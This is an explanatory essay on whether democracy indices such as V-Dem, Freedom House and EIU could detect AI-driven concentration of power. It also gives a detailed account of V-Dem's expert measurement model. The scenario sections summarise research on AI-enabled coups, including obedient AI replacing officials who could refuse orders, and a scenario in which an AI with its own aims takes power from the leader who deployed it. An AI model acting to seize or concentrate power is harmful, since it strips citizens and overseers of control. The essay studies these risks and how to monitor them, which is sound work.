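# Using democracy indices to detect concentration of power driven by AI

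## What democracy indices are and what they are used for

A democracy index is a score for how democratic a country is in a given year. Its producers build the score from many indicators, each the answer to one question about that country in that year, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive or whether voters cast their ballots in secret. Political scientists made the earliest indices to compare countries and periods, and the scores are now widely used outside universities. *Measuring Democracy*, an essay from IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, describes them as both a research tool and a factor in political decisions.

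Four producers of democracy indices are especially well known. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Freedom House, an American non-profit, publishes *Freedom in the World*. EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group, publishes the Democracy Index. The Center for Systemic Peace, a small research group in Virginia, produces Polity. All four set out to track older dangers, such as rigged elections and curbs on the courts. Whether their scores could also show artificial intelligence (AI) concentrating power depends a good deal on how those scores are produced.

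### From a country's politics to a number

The producer of a democracy index chooses a concept of democracy, picks indicators for it, scores them, and combines the scores. A 2002 article by the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen is the standard account of what can go wrong in this process. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, drew on its criteria to assess several newer indices, including the EIU's.

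The producer of an index must first define democracy, and the definition can be too narrow or too broad. EIU's definition includes political culture, which covers citizens' trust in democratic institutions and satisfaction with them. EIU argues that a democracy withers when its citizens stop caring about it. Møller and Skaaning reply that this confuses what democracy is with what sustains it. The objection matters in practice because a country's EIU score can fall when citizens lose faith in parliament, even if nobody has gained or lost any power.

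Overlapping indicators can skew an index. If three questions cover press freedom and only one covers the courts, press freedom counts three times as much, whether or not the producer intended that. The same question can also mean different things in different political systems. A lost vote of no confidence is evidence of Parliament's power over a British prime minister, but the US Congress has no such vote.

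Someone then scores each indicator, and the scale limits how much detail the score can record. On a yes-or-no scale, a country's score can stay the same through years of deterioration and then drop all at once. A finer scale picks up smaller changes, but two people are less likely to choose the same score.

The last step is combining the scores, and theuse of one formula over another reflects an assumption about whether strength in one part of democracy can make up for weakness in another. Take an index with two parts, elections (*e*) and free speech (*s*), each running from 0 to 1, and a country where *e* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1. The average, (*e* + *s*)/2, is 0.5, which puts the country halfway to full democracy. The product, *e* × *s*, is only 0.09, because good elections cannot make up for the missing speech when the scores are multiplied. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual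 and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, restate Munck and Verkuilen's advice to multiply where an attribute is necessary for democracy, give more weight to the attributes that matter more, and avoid using a plain average out of habit.

In 2002, before EIU or V-Dem had published a democracy index, Munck and Verkuilen found no existing index satisfactory on every count. They faulted Freedom House for lacking a clearly specified concept, using redundant indicators, and combining them by a simple method it did not justify. Knutsen and colleagues, who are part of the V-Dem team, say that V-Dem's rules for combining indicators follow from its concepts.

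### Narrow and broad concepts of democracy

On the narrow concept of democracy, a country is democratic if its rulers get their power by winning contested elections that incumbents can lose. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave this view its classic form in 1942, when he described democracy as a method of choosing leaders through competition for votes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his co-authors used this concept to build a dataset that classifies each country as democratic or not in each year. Munck and Verkuilen thought well of the dataset because its measure matched the concept.

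The broad concept of democracy also covers what happens between elections. Courts and legislatures must be able to check the executive, the government must respect individual rights, and the media must be free to criticise it.

Robert Dahl's idea of polyarchy lies between the two, and V-Dem's core index is based on it. In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl, an American political scientist, kept "democracy" for an ideal and used "polyarchy" for real countries that come near it. Polyarchy has two dimensions. Contestation is how freely opponents can compete for power, and participation is how much of the population may take part. Its institutions are elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; a vote for all adults; and freedom of speech and association. Those freedoms are included because an opposition that cannot speak or organise cannot really compete.

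V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) measures how far a country has the elements of polyarchy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), on the same scale, adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of electoral democracy the condition that elected officials "wield political power de facto", so winning office is not enough if somebody else makes the decisions.

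Indices that draw on Dahl do not always use his concept of democracy. Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato also start from polyarchy in their dataset, which classifies political regimes as democratic or not, but they leave out civil liberties. Møller and Skaaning judge the result to be closer to Schumpeter's concept of democracy.

An index's concept of democracy affects how much decline it can detect. Autocratization is a decline in democratic qualities in any kind of regime; when it happens in a democracy, it is usually called backsliding. In most recent cases, according to Knutsen and colleagues, elected leaders have gradually gathered power at the expense of courts, the press and civil society, and cruder methods such as stuffing ballot boxes have mattered less. An index that measures only whether elections are contested will show little of this until the incumbent can no longer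 lose. This narrow concept is still useful for testing whether weak courts lead to unfair elections, for example, because that requires a measure of elections that does not include the courts.

### The four indices side by side

V-Dem is by far the largest of the four projects. According to Nord and colleagues, more than 4,200 scholars and other experts have contributed to it, and it measures over 600 attributes of democracy. V-Dem usually has five or more experts rate each indicator for each country, and uses a statistical model to combine their ratings. At Freedom House, analysts draft a report and propose scores on 25 questions, then defend those scores in meetings with its staff and outside advisers (Freedom House 2026). EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) draws on the company's own country analysts to rate 167 countries and territories in five categories.

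Polity has a narrower focus. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* describes six component measures, which cover how a country selects its chief executive, what limits the executive's authority, and how open political competition is. Polity is also the only one of the four indices that is no longer published every year. Its main funding from the US government ended in February 2020, and the public dataset stops at 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. The Center has since posted new scores for the United States, but tracking many countries through the years of rapid AI progress requires the other three indices.

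| Index | Producer | First year covered | Scale | Who does the scoring | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI and LDI | V-Dem | 1789 | 0 to 1 | Outside country experts, usually five or more per indicator; researchers for factual items | Version 16 (March 2026), covering 2025 |
| *Freedom in the World* | Freedom House | 1972 | 0 to 100, plus the labels Free, Partly Free and Not Free | 134 staff and outside analysts, with 28 advisers | 2026 edition, covering 2025 |
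| Democracy Index | EIU | 2006 | 0 to 10 | EIU's country experts, with some data from opinion surveys | *Democracy Index 2025* (April 2026) |
| Polity | Center for Systemic Peace | 1800 | −10 to +10 | The center's own analysts | Polity5, covering years to 2018 |

### Expert-coded and observable indicators

An expert-coded indicator is based on the judgment of people who know the country. For example, V-Dem has an indicator for how likely the legislature is, in practice, to investigate unconstitutional, illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. Records alone cannot settle this, because an expert has to consider both the hearings that took place and those that should have but did not. Such an indicator can change even when the law does not. On a scale from 0 to 4, the value for the United States fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, although Congress still had its constitutional powers.

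An observable indicator is one that qualified people with the same records would score alike, such as whether the incumbent lost the last election. Many writers call such indicators "objective". Knutsen and colleagues dislike the word because coding apparently plain facts usually involves judgments that nobody sees. They suggest speaking of indicators that need more or less judgment. For example, if a president retires and his chosen successor is defeated, someone has to choose a rule for whether that counts as the incumbent losing.

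Measures that require less judgment can still be biased. Election results look the same whether an incumbent wins because voters are content or because the main rival is in prison. This bias comes from the gap between the indicator and what it stands for, so careful coding does not reduce it. Expert ratings have a different weakness. Many experts could become more pessimistic at the same time, which would lower the ratings even if democracy had not declined. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised that possibility in 2023, and Knutsen and colleagues wrote their article in reply.

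Most indices combine expert judgement with other data. Møller and Skaaning found that, of EIU's 60 indicators, 42 rest on expert evaluation, 14 on opinion surveys and 4 on public statistics. Producers that define democracy broadly tend to rely more on experts, because nobody keeps comparable worldwide records of things like self-censorship or deference to a president.

### Who relies on the scores

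Researchers have used democracy indices the longest. They treat the scores as data for studying what makes democracies emerge and break down, and what follows when they do. The Quality of Government Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that collects such datasets, calls Polity one of the most widely used resources for work on regime change. Møller and Skaaning warn researchers against swapping one index for another because the measures they compared, though mostly highly correlated, have a strikingly low correlation in some contexts.

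Producers also build new indices from existing ones. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA builds its Global State of Democracy Indices from 155 indicators that other scholars and organisations developed (*Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, 2026). Two indices that agree may therefore rely on the same ratings, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if they used separate ratings.

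Governments use the scores too. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, maintains a compilation of indices titled *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that the US Congress created in 2004, included Freedom House's ratings in its test for selecting countries to fund, so a country's score could affect its budget.

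EIU addresses investors and companies directly. In the foreword to its latest edition, it tells business leaders that the strength of institutions determines how predictable regulation is and what return investors are likely to earn on their capital. It also advertises its risk ratings to banks and multinationals in the opening pages. Because this is marketing, it doesn't show how many investors act on the scores.

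Most people encounter the indices in the news, often as a change of rank. In April 2026, *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (Sinaking, 2026) reported that the country had fallen sharply. Its score had dropped by 0.33 points on EIU's ten-point scale. India's score dropped by the same amount, but India fell only six places. The score is a better guide to change than the rank, because a country's fall in rank depends on how close its score is to those of the countries ranked near it. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* was more careful. It compared US scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU over twenty years and noted that some academics dispute such ratings.

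Numerical scores carry more authority than a written assessment of the same country would. *Measuring Democratic Governance*, an earlier critique that builds on Munck and Verkuilen, argues that this association with science helps to sell such data and comes close to misrepresenting how well anyone can measure democracy.

### Power that moves while institutions stay the same

Formal institutions are the offices, elections, courts, legislatures and rules set out in law. De facto power is the actual ability to decide what government does, whoever holds office. Suppose a government hands policing, tax inspection and the drafting of regulations to AI systems that only the president's office, or perhaps only the company that supplies them, can instruct. Elections still take place on schedule, the courts sit, the legislature votes, and no law about any of them changes. Would the country's score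 on a democracy index fall?

There is some reason to think that democracy indices might detect concentration of power driven by AI. Their producers all say that they care about practice. Freedom House gives more weight to how a government applies its laws than to the laws themselves, and the Center for Systemic Peace says that Polity measures practices and not promises. Freedom House asks whether the freely elected head of government and legislators determine the government's policies. It also asks whether people's political choices are free from domination by forces outside politics, and its guidance to analysts lists economic oligarchies among those forces.

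But a question about who really decides policy is useful only if the person answering it can find out, and software inside a ministry is harder to observe than a general who gives orders to a cabinet. Each of Freedom House's 25 questions is also worth at most four points out of 100, so if the score for who determines policy fell from 4 to 0 and nothing else changed, the country would lose only four points. A reader of the total would still have to work out whether AI contributed to the drop.

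## Stating the shift of power to be detected

"AI is concentrating power" is too vague a description to determine whether a country's score should fall. A president who no longer needs the army's goodwill has gained power in a different way from a software company that every ministry depends on, and an index might detect one change but miss the other. To judge an index, a reader needs specific cases, with details of who gains power, by what steps, and what formally stays the same.

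### Who would win a disagreement

De facto power is harder to see than the formal authority set out in a constitution. A practical way to find it is to ask who would get their way in a disagreement. If police officers would refuse a president's order to shut down a newspaper, they hold part of the power to decide whether it is published, though no statute gives them that power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that informal constraints of this kind may do more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they must avoid alienating too many of them.

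Power like the officers' leaves few traces until someone tests it. If AI took over their work, the president would immediately become more powerful, even without closing any newspapers for years.

Rose Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, she described how far de facto power could diverge from formal power. In her scenario, candidates still compete and the one who promises voters the most generous benefits wins, but a handful of people behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. According to Qureshi, the interviewer, Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will carry over to AI workforces.

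In each of the four cases below, somebody loses some of their ability to say no.

| Case | Who gains power | Who can no longer easily refuse | What stays the same on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that obeys the executive replaces officials, police or soldiers | The president or prime minister | State employees | The constitution, the courts, the election calendar |
| 2. The state depends on a company's AI | The company's owners and managers | Ministers and legislators | Elected offices and the legislature's right to regulate |
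| 3. Officials sign decisions that AI systems in practice make | Whoever sets up the systems, or nobody in particular | Officials, and those who are supposed to question them | Offices, signatures, hearings, oversight boards |
| 4. The state needs citizens' work and taxes less | Those who control the state and its AI revenue | Citizens | The vote, the parties, the parliament |

None of these has to end in disaster to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction would fail. A democracy index only has to detect that power has shifted, which is easier than predicting either outcome.

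### Case 1: AI that obeys replaces people who could refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader who wants to go beyond the law has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. An AI system built to follow the leader's instructions would do none of this.

The change could begin because AI is cheaper and faster than staff. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments will like systems that neither take bribes nor build up a following. Human posts then disappear through retirement and hiring freezes, until too few people remain to block an unlawful order. This can happen without any constitutional amendment. A government must also normally avoid doing too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its soldiers, but this could constrain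 it less if it needed fewer soldiers.

Rivalry between states also pushes them to replace people with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators, and that holding back may come to look irresponsible.

The best objection is that AI might refuse orders too. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one reader argues that good values are a key defence because developers can build AI with some notion of its proper purpose, and it will then resist attempts to use it for one person's ends. If that worked, AI police would have something like the conscience of the human officers they replaced. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority may remove protections that become inconvenient,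 and an army may not want weapons that can disobey.

Another reader, discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, thinks a leader who uses AI to seize power could lose it to the AI if the system has aims of its own. The leader has to trust the AI with force and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check. Elected institutions would lose power whether the leader or the AI ended up in charge.

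There is evidence of the build-up, but not of a force that has lost the ability to refuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian practices in different kinds of regime. It found that the same features recurred across regimes, including centralised data and the integration of administrative and military infrastructure. The systems did not have to be especially advanced or accurate to enable these practices.

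### Case 2: the state depends on a company's AI

A rentier lives on income from something it controls, such as an oilfield, and a rentier state lives on such income instead of taxing its people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the leading AI companies to become "the new rentiers". The companies would collect a share of nearly all economic activity by selling AI to the firms and governments that use it to replace workers. They would then hold economic power that only states have had until now.

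A company can turn economic power into influence over policy when the government depends on it. For example, a tax authority might move its casework to one company's models, and the staff who used to do it might leave. Returning to human caseworkers or changing supplier would then take years. When the government next considers a law the company dislikes, the company can hint that it might raise its prices, invest elsewhere or restrict what its models do. It may not need to say anything if ministers already see the risk. Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider loop in which companies spend their gains on shaping policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies bring them further gains.

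*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes but the most thorough reply to Kulveit and colleagues, expresses doubt that such pressures would overwhelm governments. It argues that governments can regulate companies, and that few parties would have to agree because there are few leading AI companies and few leading states. This is a serious point, but a handful of suppliers is also harder to replace than a hundred, even if it is easier to regulate.

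Business influence is also not new. *Unequal Democracies*, a discussion of research on redistribution, cites the common criticism that even in the most democratic states, those in power have often sided with narrower interests than the general population's. The shift to detect is therefore an increase in one company's influence that comes from the state's dependence on it. Lobbying alone would not count.

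The market for language models is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let one company's software use another's model. The estimate does not cover government ministries, and a government with three competing suppliers can still bargain with each by threatening to switch to another.

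Exclusive access to the most capable systems is another route to influence, and *AI-enabled coups* lists it as a risk factor. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a forum post, applies this risk factor to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which a small coalition of organisations controls access to capabilities that Davidson and co-authors class as useful for a coup. The post accepts that the intentions appear genuine but argues that exclusive access is still a risk. However, having access to a capability does not in itself amount to having a say over policy.

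### Case 3: officials sign what AI decides

Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who "ostensibly make the decisions" while relying more and more on AI. They first ask it which laws to pass, then have it write them, and eventually need it to tell them what the law is. Each step saves time and may well improve the result. Oversight boards still meet and ministers still sign off on decisions, but the reasoning behind a recommendation can become too complex for people to review without more AI.

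It is hard to say who gains power in this case. If the president's office or a supplier writes the instructions, this is a version of one of the first two cases. If nobody steers the system closely, officials lose power and no identifiable person gains it, so an analyst who looks for a general or an oligarch behind the government will not find one.

The line between taking advice and giving up a decision is also unclear. Suppose a benefits office accepts 99% of an AI system's recommendations. Its officials may be approving them without review, or the recommendations may be good. The officials still hold the decision if one who disagreed could understand the system's reasons, overrule it and keep the job. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence as an open research question.

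*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions whether handing decisions over to AI is bad at all. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI system that reliably served people's interests could increase their effective control over what happens to them. Refusing to hand decisions over to such a system might therefore be a grave mistake. The paper also argues that people with formal power would keep it, because truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it.

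Much of this disagreement is about whose interests the system serves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because designers, ministers and citizens can want different things. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy also requires elected officials to hold power in practice, and they do not if they can no longer overrule the system, even if its decisions are excellent.

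Parts of this case already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight among the features that recur across regimes. These features do not depend on how good the AI is, so officials may defer to systems that are not good.

### Case 4: the state needs its citizens less

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. If AI did most of the work, the first reason would largely disappear. A government would get less of its revenue from taxes on wages and more from AI companies' payments, so it would lose little money by neglecting schools or ignoring a strike. Citizens with less income and no work to withhold would find it harder to press their demands, though they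 could still vote.

Paying everyone an income from AI profits might not restore the balance of power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, whereas in the past citizens had leverage over the state.

The argument relies on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine's own examples show how much outcomes vary among resource-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti,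 which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue has the same effects as oil revenue, it may pose little threat to established democracies.

Drago and Laine answer that AI is worse than oil because it does not run out, which gives a state less reason to develop the rest of its economy, and because it can replace soldiers and bureaucrats as well as taxpayers. Simon Lermen, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, was not persuaded by the comparison, because Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways. Lermen also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous.

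Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that in the scenarios of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work, every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance that changed their course, and people may react to AI well before it has taken away their bargaining power. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but a weaker reason to expect no shift at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though sceptical, accepts that power could concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials in this way.

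No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo get nearly the same share of revenue from natural resources and have very different governments, so this share shows only that the incentive is present.

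### Four tests of an instrument

Here, an instrument is anything a reader might use to detect one of these shifts, whether a whole index, a single indicator or a set of tax statistics. It has to pass four tests: its concept must cover the shift, its score must change enough to notice, the change must come soon enough to be useful, and the score must not change when no shift has happened.

Better data will not help if an index's concept of democracy leaves something out. An index that measures only whether elections are contested would not detect that an official can no longer overrule a computer. The fourth case is subtler, because a weaker incentive to listen to citizens is a cause of democratic decline but not yet a decline. Even a perfectly accurate democracy index could show no change until the government acted on that incentive, while tax statistics might reveal the weaker incentive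 years earlier.

How far a score must move to indicate a shift of power depends on how much it moves in a year without one. Combining indicators also dilutes a fall in any one of them, as with Freedom House's four-point questions. In a plain average of *n* indicators, a fall of *d* in one lowers the index by *d*/*n*. With 50 indicators on a scale from 0 to 1, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in one of them lowers the index by 0.01. A reader who suspects a particular shift should therefore check the relevant indicator as well as the index, although a single indicator usually fluctuates more.

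"Soon enough" means while a parliament, a court or the voters could still reverse the change. V-Dem's data for 2025 came out in March 2026, so a shift in January 2025 would have taken 14 months to reach readers, even if the experts spotted it at once. That delay may be tolerable for a slow change in how a state raises money. In the first case, the warning must come while the leader is still replacing people, because by the time of the first unlawful order there may be nobody left to refuse it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, which is true only if somebody can see them emerging. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, partly because there are few outside reference points for measuring how well a state still serves its people.

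Real shifts of power are likely to be rare, so most alarms could be false even if the instrument is usually right. If power has really shifted in 10 of 170 countries, an instrument that catches 80% of real shifts flags 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 160 countries, it adds 16 false alarms, and only a third of its alarms are real. Some measures are especially prone to such mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a sign that people are losing control over the law, but laws can grow more complex for many reasons unrelated to AI. A count of the AI systems a government uses would rise as it adopted more of them, even if officials still made every decision. Raising the threshold for an alarm would prevent some false alarms, but the instrument would also miss more real shifts.

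## How V-Dem turns expert ratings into estimates

V-Dem relies on expert ratings for most of the questions that could reveal a shift of de facto power. A statistical model, called the measurement model, combines these ratings into estimates and gives each estimate an uncertainty range. To judge whether a fall in an estimate is real, a reader needs to know which differences between experts the model corrects for and which it assumes do not exist.

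### The experts and their task

V-Dem's country experts are mostly academics, and about three quarters of them have a doctorate. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project picks them. An expert must know the subject of the questions, usually shown by an advanced degree in the social sciences, law or history, by publications, or by a career in a field such as journalism or the courts. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a political party or senior officials. At least three of the five experts on each subject should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, though V-Dem relaxes this rule where local experts would be in danger or would not be independent of the regime. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly for their safety and partly because some governments have an interest in influencing their scores. Experts who rate historical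 periods, such as the years before 1900, can choose to be named.

None of these criteria concerns technology. V-Dem does run a survey about the internet and social media, but an expert on legislatures or courts may know little about the software a ministry uses. If power shifted through that software, all five experts could miss it.

Most of V-Dem's roughly 4,200 experts rate only one country. V-Dem groups its questions into surveys on subjects such as elections, the judiciary and the media, and gives experts only the surveys that match their knowledge. It aims for five experts per survey in each country, and for the 2026 data it recruited 5.1 on average. Small and little-studied countries sometimes have fewer.

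Each expert works alone and chooses one answer for each year, along with a figure for how confident they are in it. Most questions have an ordinal scale, on which the answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. One question asks whether people are free from political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to get rid of opponents. In shortened form, the possible answers are:

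- 0: killings are systematic, and top leaders typically incite and approve them
- 1: killings are frequent, and top leaders do not actively try to prevent them
- 2: killings are occasional, and top leaders typically do not incite or approve them
- 3: there are a few isolated killings, which top leaders do not incite or approve
- 4: there are no political killings

Two experts who know of the same three deaths could still disagree about whether they were "occasional" or "isolated". They may also know of different deaths, because governments hide such killings. The measurement model treats the first kind of disagreement, about standards, separately from the second, about facts.

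### From a true value to an answer

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of V-Dem's model. The model belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models best known from educational testing, where they estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. V-Dem uses its model to estimate things that also can't be observed directly, such as how free a country is from political killings.

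The model assumes that each country has a true value, *z*, in each period. This value lies on a continuous scale on which most countries fall within a few points of zero, and higher is better. An expert perceives the true value with some error, *e*:

perceived value = *z* + *e*

The errors are random and average out to zero. Their typical size, σ, differs between experts, and an expert with a small σ is more reliable.

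The expert then turns the perceived value into one of the five answers. The model represents this step with four rater thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, the points on the underlying scale where the expert moves from one answer to the next. An expert answers 3 if the perceived value lies between τ₃ and τ₄, and 4 if it lies above τ₄. Each expert has their own thresholds. An expert with high thresholds is strict, because a country has to do better to get the same answer.

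Together, these assumptions give the probability of each answer *k*:

P(answer = *k*) = Φ((τₖ₊₁ − *z*)/σ) − Φ((τₖ − *z*)/σ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below *x*. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ is plus infinity.

For example, an expert whose errors have a typical size of 1 might rate a country with a true value of 0.8. If the expert's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, they answer 3 when they perceive a value between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of a 3 is Φ(0.7) − Φ(−0.3), or 0.758 − 0.382, which is about 0.38. A second expert is equally reliable, but their thresholds are all 0.5 higher, at −1, 0, 1 and 2.

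| Answer | Probability, first expert | Probability, stricter expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.376 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.115 |

When rating the same country, the first expert most often answers 3 and the stricter one most often answers 2. Over many such ratings, their averages would be 2.75 and 2.29. An index that simply averaged the answers would therefore rank a country with strict experts below an identical country with lenient ones.

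### How the model estimates each expert's strictness

Experts who rate the same country are fairly easy to compare because they rate the same years. If one expert's ratings are usually a step lower than the others' but rise and fall with them, the model adjusts by estimating higher thresholds for that expert.

Comparing experts from different countries is much harder. Suppose the experts on one country mostly answer 3 and those on another mostly answer 2. The second country might be worse, or its experts might be stricter, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings if nobody has rated both countries. V-Dem uses three sources of overlapping ratings to deal with this.

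Bridge coders are experts who rate at least one additional country over a long period, starting in either 1900 or 2005. V-Dem has between 600 and 700 of them. Because they presumably apply much the same standards to each country they rate, their ratings link the experts on those countries. A long period also tends to include good and bad years, which helps V-Dem estimate several of an expert's thresholds. But few people know a second country well enough to do this.

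Lateral coders rate several countries at a single point in time, usually January 2012. The 350 lateral coders rated 5.5 countries each on average, so each one links more countries than a bridge coder does but provides much less information about each country. Some rated a country very differently from its regular experts, which made its score jump in the one year they had rated. V-Dem now uses lateral coders' ratings to estimate thresholds, but not to estimate the scores of the countries they rated.

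Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary countries, with no names or dates. Any expert can rate them using the same information, so differences in the answers mostly reflect differences in standards. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near the boundary between two answers, where a small difference in strictness is most likely to show. It has included vignettes in its surveys since 2015–16, but they are optional, and experts who take part usually see them for only about a fifth of their questions. Some vignettes work badly because experts disagree about which imaginary country is better. V-Dem reviews the vignettes after each update, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the worst performers.

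Even with all three sources, many experts have little overlap with anyone abroad. The model fills the gap with priors, which are assumptions about what values are plausible before it takes the ratings into account. One set of priors clusters the thresholds by country:

- an expert's threshold lies near the average for experts on the same country
- that country average lies near the world average

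Clustering helps when an expert has used only part of the scale. If an expert has given a peaceful country only 4s, there is almost no evidence of where they draw the line between 0 and 1, so the model relies on its estimates for similar experts. Clustering also fits a pattern in the data. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as age, sex and education predicted experts' ratings, and found that only country of origin did so consistently, with experts from the country being rated giving harsher ratings.

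The model also has a prior for the true values. Standard models of this type start by assuming that every country is average. When V-Dem tried that, the assumption pulled the estimates for some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale, even though experts had given those countries perfect ratings for decades. For the Netherlands, the estimate for political killings got worse in 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that there had been none. V-Dem now starts each estimate from the average of the experts' answers, weighted by their confidence, and the model moves the estimate away from that average where the overlapping ratings support this.

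The drawback is that where experts' ratings overlap little, the model is close to a simple average and does not correct for differences in how strictly experts rate. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have enough data to compare standards fully across countries. It is therefore safer to compare a country with its own past than with another country in the same year. This suits readers looking for a shift of power within a country.

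### From several ratings to one estimate

The model gives more weight to reliable experts. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017), by two of the model's developers, shows why with ratings of political killings. One expert on Russia rated the Stalin years as the freest from political killings in the whole period, while nearly all the others put them at the bottom. Different thresholds cannot explain a rating that moves in the opposite direction from the other experts' ratings. The model treats such an expert as unreliable and gives their ratings very little weight.

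If V-Dem could observe the value *p* that each expert perceived, its best estimate of the true value would be a weighted average:

estimate = (*m* + Σβ*p*) / (1 + Σβ)

In this formula, *m* is the starting value from the prior, β is 1/σ, and Σ means a sum over all the experts. With five experts whose β is 1, each expert and the starting value have a weight of one sixth. The standard deviation of the estimate would be 1/√6, or about 0.41. The real uncertainty is larger because V-Dem sees only the answers and has to estimate the perceived values, thresholds and reliabilities together. It does this by drawing 1,800 plausible combinations of them, and it publishes the median of the draws as its estimate.

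V-Dem also uses the draws to calculate a credible interval, and normally publishes the range that contains the true value with a probability of 68% if the model's assumptions hold. It counts a change as significant if the intervals before and after it do not overlap. In the example with five experts, the estimate would have to fall by more than 0.82 to meet that test. This is only a rule of thumb, and Pemstein and colleagues recommend using the draws to calculate the probability that the value fell.

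V-Dem also converts its estimates back to the scale that the experts used. It calculates the probability that a typical expert would give each answer, multiplies each answer by its probability, and adds the results. If a typical expert had the first set of thresholds above, a true value of 0.8 would become 2.75. An indicator can therefore have a value between two answers, even though each expert had to choose a single answer. The conversion distorts distances, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 may not reflect the same change in the original estimate as a fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

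### Stable periods, sudden changes and new experts

The model treats any stretch of time in which no expert changes their answer as a single observation. Experts often rate a whole period at once, and the online form lets them drag one answer across many years. Counting fifty identical ratings as fifty separate judgments would greatly overstate the experts' reliability and make the credible intervals much too narrow.

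An estimate stays the same until at least one expert picks a different answer. Suppose a country's true value slips from 1.4 to 0.6 over a decade, and experts make no random errors. An expert who answers 3 for any value between 0.5 and 1.5 answers 3 throughout. A stricter expert, whose threshold between 2 and 3 is at 1, moves from 3 to 2 partway through. A panel with varied standards can therefore pick up a slow decline that a panel with identical standards could miss, although the signal may come from only one or two people.

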